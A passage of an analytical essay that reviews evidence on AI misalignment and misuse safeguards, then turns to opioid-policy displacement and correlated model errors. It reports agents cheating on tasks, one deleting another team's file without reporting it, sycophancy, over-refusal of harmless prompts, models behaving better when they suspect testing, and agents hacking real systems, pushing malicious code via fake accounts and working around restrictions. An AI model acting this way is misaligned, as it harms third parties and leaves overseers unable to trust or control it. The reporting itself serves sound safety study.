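Work of this kind is also starting to need fewer resources. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and an agent that works by improving a benchmark score can't fix a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

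### How often do agents cheat?

Reward hacking gives the best public comparison between developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

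Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
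| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences near the top are uncertain. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

These figures suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal, but they don't show which choices, because the models differ in size and ability as well as in safety training. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and is among the most capable models on the market, so a capable agent need not cheat often. Scores also vary widely within companies. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

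Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with them, but it says it pays for the public tests itself. It also keeps the test scenarios secret, so developers can't easily train on them as Anthropic did with the blackmail dilemmas. A model that scores well on tests of cheating isn't necessarily safe in other respects. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. Models from different developers also differ in how well they resist misuse.

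Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions increased cheating in four models. Cheating was also displaced within individual models, from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

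Models that cheat often have enough information to know they are breaking a rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. When researchers later asked the models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating probably missed some cases.

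### One update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 an OpenAI update briefly made GPT-4o worse. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the cause of the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Among other changes, OpenAI had started to reward the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its trials with a small share of users went well. Those trials partly measured whether people liked the responses,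 so flattery would have improved the results.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. Few public health measures have removed an exposure from so many people so quickly. OpenAI could do this because every copy of the model ran on its own computers.

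Nobody has published a count of the people the flattery harmed, so the size of the damage is unknown. The rollback only undid OpenAI's own change, so it counts as a success mainly because it shows how much a developer can do for users once it notices a fault. The original release illustrates Rose's worry about mass medication. A change that seems to help in a small trial can have an effect that the trial did not test for, and that effect then reaches everybody.

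### When the training rewards the wrong thing

The thumbs-up signal is one example of a more general problem with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A model can earn a high score by pleasing the grader without doing what the developer wanted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested for this directly, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. Because the run left out safety training, the result can't show how the released o3 would behave. But it suggests that the ordinary process of making a model more capable also makes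 its behavior worse, so safety training has to counteract that effect as well as supply what the process leaves out.

Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. If this holds widely, the rates in Gray Swan's table matter for the risk of such misconduct as well as for the quality of an agent's work.

Developers do not yet know how to make good conduct spread as dependably. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported training that generalised very well. The two accounts are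 compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found a few that generalised, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Still, the earlier work alone would leave a reader too optimistic. Leading models were still failing Lynch and colleagues' new test scenarios in the summer of 2026.

Training failures are also getting harder to notice. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic's researchers are therefore building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Some of these tools already support the company's monitoring, but the researchers don't consider them reliable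 enough to be the main defence.

### Two ways that safety training can backfire

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lead it to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents 250 safe prompts of this sort, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer, so even then the problem was not inherent in safety training. A developer can adjust for it as long as somebody measures how often the model refuses honest users as well as dangerous ones.

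A more serious problem is that a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained o3 to reason about written principles against deception before it acted. Its rate of covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests that differed from the training. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement, though nobody knows how much, may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

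A model that behaves well in tests but badly in real use presents a problem similar to masked hypertension, in which a patient's blood pressure is normal in the clinic but high at home. Doctors can detect masked hypertension by sending the patient home with a portable monitor. AI developers can try to do the same by studying records of real use, but the most dangerous situations are rare in those records, which is why developers invent test scenarios.

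### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026 most of the evidence on misaligned agents came from fictional scenarios. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have since hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Faisal puts the number of agents in the OpenAI case, the attack on Hugging Face, at roughly 1,200. These incidents make it much harder to object, as a sceptic reasonably could before, that a model which blackmails an imaginary employee might never harm a real one.

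The most closely studied case involves Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no harm resulted.

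Two conditions made this more likely. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The incident is therefore evidence about what training alone had achieved, but it doesn't show how often a customer's copy would do the same.

One innocent explanation is that the model assumed everything it encountered was part of the exercise. AISI tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) by replaying the scenario and, in some replays, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The rate of attack did not fall. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. As in the cheating tests, the model could answer correctly about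 its conduct without acting on that answer.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Schoen and colleagues faced the same uncertainty, which now affects the evidence on a model that had attacked a real project.

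Confusion is a more plausible explanation for four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises built by one partner company. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had put them online. A model that believed this had some reason to think its targets were not real.

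Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed, and discovered only while gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, so the rate among models that had both the opportunity and a reason to attack could be far higher than four in 481 million, as the nine runs out of 43 suggest.

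Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported one example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

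Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI has also stopped enabling internet access by default. These remedies changed the test environment and left the models unchanged. Like account review, disconnecting a company's own evaluations counts as per-model work, but it doesn't depend on the models being aligned. It also has limited use outside testing, because customers buy agents largely to act on the internet.

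### How much credit has alignment earned?

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, and developers want some credit for that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage from any misalignment that remained. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

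Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that the public version left out made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

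The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. Those terms would normally favour the company, which makes the criticism more credible.

If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that alignment works, just as the low rate of heart attacks among twenty-year-olds is poor evidence that statins work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a dangerous situation is the chance that the model attempts serious harm multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose also that training cuts the rate of attempts from 22% to 1%, as it did on Anthropic's three tests.

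| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk before training | Risk after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 in 100 | 0.1 in 100 |

The training reduces the risk by the same proportion in both rows. While the model is weak, though, the risk is tiny with or without the training, so nobody could tell from incident records whether the training had worked. The benefit becomes large only when the model is capable enough to succeed, and by then it would be very dangerous to believe wrongly that the training had worked.

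Low capability is also a protection that developers are working hard to remove. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

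Some people at Anthropic hold a similar combination of views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise write that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

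The case for crediting alignment is stronger when it comes to reducing ordinary harms. A chatbot doesn't need exceptional abilities to encourage a suicidal teenager, so limited capability can't explain why bad responses to such users became rarer in 2025. It also can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than weaker models. Developers can test whether a change reduced harms like these by counting failures before and after it.

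## Do harms move to the least protected model?

Counting failures before and after a change in training works well for harms that occur within one product. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal can try another model if the first one refuses. Harm that is blocked at one model but reappears through another model or method is called displacement. A developer's records show how many attempts its safeguards blocked, but not how many of those attempts succeeded elsewhere.

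Suppose safeguards block B attempts, and a share d of them succeeds elsewhere. The net gain is

B(1 − d)

If the safeguards block 1,000 attempts, they prevent 800 successful attempts when d is 0.2 but only 100 when d is 0.9. The developer's own records look the same in both cases.

This formula holds when a displaced attempt does as much harm as the original would have done. If it does s times as much harm, the net gain is B(1 − ds). The table shows the net gain for 1,000 blocked attempts.

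| Share that succeeds elsewhere (d) | Relative harm of each (s) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 550 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −350 |

An attacker who has to settle for a weaker model may do less damage, as in the third row. In the last row, the safeguard increases total harm because the substitute is more harmful than the original. Economists have studied one such case, involving a painkiller, in detail.

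### What happened when OxyContin became harder to misuse

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over twelve hours. Some people crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was much harder to crush. The new pill still relieved pain for patients who swallowed it whole, and its price did not change. The redesign was about as good as a safeguard on a single product can be, because it made misuse harder with very little burden on legitimate users.

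*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin overdose deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Heroin has similar effects and was cheap and widely available. The timing alone doesn't show that the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin to deter abuse caused the rise in heroin deaths, since states were also restricting opioid prescriptions.

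Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill caused the rise, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse. From 2011, they rose faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolating to the whole country, they attributed up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

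Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not. This makes it less likely that some broader opioid policy caused the rise.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly records to look for when the trend changed. For heroin deaths, the most likely month was September 2010, one month after the reformulation. They also divided the states into four groups by oxycodone use and heroin deaths before the reformulation. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly afterwards in three of the groups, but not in the states where both oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high.

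Evans and colleagues summarise their results by saying that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. This is stronger than their statistics support, because failing to rule out one-for-one replacement nationally doesn't establish that it happened. Their comparison of states suggests that displacement was lower where heroin was harder to get, though this became less clear when they added data from 2013 onwards.

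Other explanations account for less of the change. Florida was closing clinics that sold opioids to visitors from many other states. Evans and colleagues calculate that these closures explain at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in the states that had relied on the clinics. Some researchers objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but that slow rise doesn't explain the sudden acceleration.

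Most users did not switch to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, of whom a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin. But even a limited shift can cancel the benefit if the substitute is much deadlier. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If 1,000 people stop misusing pills, about 1.5 fewer of them die each year. If 300 of them take up heroin instead, it kills about 1.5 of them each year, which offsets the lives saved. These rates are averages, and the people who crushed their pills probably already faced a higher risk than other users.

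### The longer-term effects

Some hoped the new pill would do more good over time by discouraging people from starting to misuse opioids. Alpert raised this possibility in a research summary from the American Economic Association. Two researchers from the original study later tested it with data up to 2017.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, estimate that the reformulation raised the national rate of overdose deaths by 1.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017. They also found no decline in the number of people entering opioid treatment for the first time, which they would have expected if fewer people were becoming dependent.

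Their explanation is that the new pill pushed users into the illegal market, and suppliers responded to the extra demand. Dealers began to mix in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, and it later appeared in cocaine too. The new pill may therefore have contributed to the deaths of people who had never used OxyContin.

The national figures extrapolate a long way, because they compare the United States with an imaginary country in which nobody had misused OxyContin. A comparison closer to the data gives a smaller but still serious effect. Powell and Pacula estimate that the change caused about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 in a state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation higher.

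The same safeguard can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on what researchers count. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, which examines the debate over requiring such pills, notes that poisonings and deaths related to OxyContin fell after the new version came out, but that its benefit to the whole population remained in dispute. A study of one product can be correct about that product and still miss harm that moved elsewhere. AI developers face the same problem when they judge safeguards by the misuse they see on their own services.

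Displacement is common enough in drug policy that specialists call it the "balloon effect", because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. But displacement may have been unusually bad with OxyContin, because many of its users were dependent on opioids and a cheap, more dangerous substitute was available. Someone who wants to write a fraudulent email has no comparable dependence, and the substitute model is usually less capable than the one that refused.

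### How easily can attackers change models?

Alpert and colleagues distinguish two ways harm can move, and both are happening with AI. Users can switch to another product, or new suppliers can enter the market to meet the demand.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks that use AI agents. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining security-testing tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software uses a model, and these resellers give customers access to a model without the developer's permission.

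Some of this access is stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen API keys. A key works like a password, and the provider bills its owner for any use.

Resold access can also weaken account review. If a reseller spread the hundred requests from the earlier phishing example evenly across ten accounts, the probability that each account belonged to a phisher would rise to only about 0.03% instead of 58%. The developer could still detect the pattern by linking the accounts, but that is harder than reviewing them one at a time.

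The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers have alternatives to an ordinary account with a leading developer, but it doesn't measure displacement. Some of these attackers may have turned to open models after a closed model refused them. Others may have chosen open models from the start because they were cheap. Stronger safeguards on closed models would have displaced only the first group. To estimate d, researchers would need to follow attackers across services, and no single developer has the records to do that.

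How much an attacker loses by switching to a less protected model depends on how much less capable that model is. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months in August.

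The gap in general ability appears to be smaller. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of overall capability; its earlier estimate was three months. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because some developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests.

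Attackers may not need to look beyond closed models to find weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards against dangerous misuse were extremely uneven across leading models.

### When friction is enough

Safeguards can still reduce harm if some people won't make the effort to switch models. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment can slow down casual attackers.

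*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this effect. The developer pays testers to get around its safeguards and records how long it takes them. It then estimates how long a novice would need to carry out an attack with the protected model, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. The novices in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The paper is a worked example of the method and doesn't report how many real attackers any safeguard has deterred.

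A simplified example shows why other models matter. Suppose that, of 100 people who consider an attack, 40 would work on it for at least one month, 30 for at least two months, and 10 for at least six. If an unprotected leading model let them finish in one month, 40 would succeed. If safeguards on that model increased the time to six months, only 10 would.

But if a weaker open-weight model lets people finish in two months, they will use that instead, and 30 will succeed. The safeguards block 30 attempts, but 20 of them succeed elsewhere, so d is about 0.67 and the net gain is 10. Those 10 are people who would have spent one month on the attack but not two. Friction is therefore more effective against impulsive or poorly motivated people than against a professional criminal group, which can spread the extra work of switching over many victims.

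Switching models also takes time. FAR.AI expects a refused attacker to try several models, and says the attacker may give up or attract attention before finding one that complies. Even a modest safeguard might therefore help if developers share information about the people who test it. Otherwise, each developer may see only one or two suspicious requests.

Displacement can also make an attacker harder to detect, because someone who runs an open-weight model on private computers has no account for a developer to review. A refusal that sends a determined attacker to an open model may reduce the attacker's abilities but also remove a chance to catch them. Developers therefore have a reason to investigate serious cases as well as refuse the requests.

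### What can a lead of a few months achieve?

Another argument for safeguards is that they delay attackers. If the most dangerous new abilities appear first in protected models, defenders can prepare before attackers get the same abilities from an open-weight model.

On this view, d changes over time. Suppose safeguards on a new model block 100 attempts a month. For the first six months there is no good substitute, and d is 0.2. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears, and d rises to 0.9. In the first year, the safeguards prevent 540 of 1,200 successful attempts, 480 of them before the open model appears. In the second year they prevent only 120, so most of the direct benefit comes from the months before the open model appears.

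The indirect benefit could be larger, but it depends on how quickly defenders act. If a hospital needs four months to strengthen its systems against a new kind of attack, a six-month lead is enough. If it needs a year, it will be exposed for six months instead of twelve, and if it never acts, the lead only postpones the attack.

The NCSC's findings give some reason for pessimism about this. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that existing good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Many organisations therefore had time to protect themselves but didn't use it. A few more months would help most where defenders have a specific plan, such as fixing a known software flaw, and the staff to carry it out.

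For a closed model's lead over open models to delay misuse, its safeguards also have to work from the day of release. If attackers can easily get around those safeguards, they don't have to wait for an open model.

### A common minimum standard

Alpert and colleagues found that making one opioid harder to misuse did little good while others remained available. If the same holds for AI, the remedy would be to protect all models of similar ability at once.

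Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker is willing to try all five. If only four companies have strong safeguards, the attacker uses the fifth company's model, and the other four companies' safeguards don't prevent the attack. If the fifth company adopts the same safeguards, the attack fails. The benefit of one company's safeguards can therefore depend almost entirely on what its competitors do.

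This gives developers less incentive to protect their models. Clymer and colleagues have developers measure the risk a model adds by comparing a world with the model to one without it. That is sensible for assessing one release, but if an equally capable, unprotected model is already available, a second one may appear to add almost no risk. Each developer can then use its competitors' weak safeguards to justify its own, even though everyone would be safer if all developers improved theirs.

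A minimum standard for safeguards would address this problem. FAR.AI has published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists types of attack that a leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already have working defences against. This makes it harder to object that the standard demands the impossible, although smaller developers may still find the defences expensive to build and maintain.

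FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard before public bodies buy them, and that the standard could serve as a reference point for international coordination. Purchasing rules would give developers that want government contracts a reason to comply, but would have much less influence over those that don't. FAR.AI wrote both the standard and the test, so a government would need to check that they cover the right dangers before relying on them.

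If every leading developer met the standard, safeguards on individual models would together work as an ecosystem-wide measure. The standard would still be a minimum, and FAR.AI says that passing it does not certify a model as secure.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem because their users can remove the safeguards. A standard could cover the tests a developer runs before publishing the weights, or set conditions for publishing them at all, but it could not make every later copy comply. If a standard applied only to closed models, attackers could still use open ones, which are currently some months behind. Even universal compliance would not prevent all misuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own.

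## Can models that are safe one by one be dangerous together?

Jones and colleagues studied how a person who intends harm can combine models. Models can also do damage together when nobody intends it. Rose's causes of incidence are easy to miss because everyone in a population shares them. AI models can likewise share a weakness, or develop one only when they interact. Developers mostly test one model at a time, so they can easily miss both kinds of problem.

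### When every system fails the same person

If one bank's software wrongly rejects someone, they can apply to another bank, but this only helps if the second bank's software doesn't make the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "systemic failure" for when every available system is wrong about the same person. In the paper's example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two have no job, but if each company rejects different people, everyone still has a chance somewhere. Each company's error rate is 20% either way, so checking the companies one at a time would not reveal the difference.

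Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed together on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472).

Improving one system at a time did little to reduce systemic failures, the cases that every system gets wrong. When a system became more accurate, only about 10% of the errors it corrected were on cases that all its rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's tool for judging the tone of reviews corrected 303 errors in one dataset, and none of them was a systemic failure.

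Those systems each did one narrow task. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied general-purpose language models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

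Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models also make similar errors in tasks closer to real use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that the errors are similar because developers train the models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to train them on human ratings, and build them on similar designs. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap in errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture.

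Asking several models and taking the majority answer may therefore not help much. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

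Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were rejected unfairly.

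Overlap can benefit some people. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and moved down its list if its first choice took another job. When firms used more similar models, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the most popular applicants could choose among several offers. The firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, because the models' accuracy made up for their similarity.

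### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two models might fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that both models always answer correctly, and each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Both models score 80%. A researcher who assumes that all questions are equally hard will expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. The figure will be 76%, even if the models' errors on the hard questions are independent.

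Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the leaderboard data. They used a statistical method from exam research that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. With this method, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study, so this is partly a researcher qualifying his own earlier result.

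But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if every model has the same blind spot. Researchers in Rose's imagined country where everyone smokes would make a similar mistake and attribute lung cancer to inherited susceptibility. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, these seemed to have almost no errors in common. The overlap among them reappeared when models from other developers were added. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the shared errors in the leaderboard data come from shared blind spots or from hard questions.

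If every diagnostic system misses a patient's illness, the patient is harmed either way, but the remedy depends on why the systems failed. If the illness is hard to recognise, a hospital gains little by buying systems from several suppliers. If the systems all learned the same mistake from the same data, a doctor or a differently trained system might catch the illness. In one set of photographs that Toups and colleagues examined, people had no difficulty with the images that every system got wrong, so at least some shared failures are not simply hard cases.

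### Do better models overlap more?

Better models do seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models more often chose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models after excluding comparisons between models from the same company. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend, because two excellent models will agree on the correct answer even if the test marks it wrong.

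Models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models each fail on 20% of cases, and when one fails the other also fails half the time, so they fail together on 10% of cases. Two stronger models might each fail on 5% of cases, and when one fails the other also fails 80% of the time, so they fail together on only 4%. Better models may therefore reduce the number of people whom every system fails, while making a second opinion from another model less useful.

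Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what overlap could do to a financial market. They separated each AI trader's decision into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder caused by everything else. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

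(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In an experiment with seven language models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of traders would have cancelled only about half of one trader's variance. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, whereas sharing a developer made no significant difference. But the evidence for a trend is fairly weak, because seven models give only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

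Ross and colleagues then simulated whole markets. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. In another version, every AI trader saw the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. With this commentary, the average pricing error in markets with only AI traders reached five to seven times the baseline. One model traded in the wrong direction more than half the time.

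The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The commentary included an instruction to use the lower value, and all the AI traders in each market were copies of one model, so much of their agreement came from the simulation's design. The simulation showed that similar traders help when their shared information is right and can do great damage when it is wrong, but not that better models made markets worse.

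### Groups that behave differently from their members

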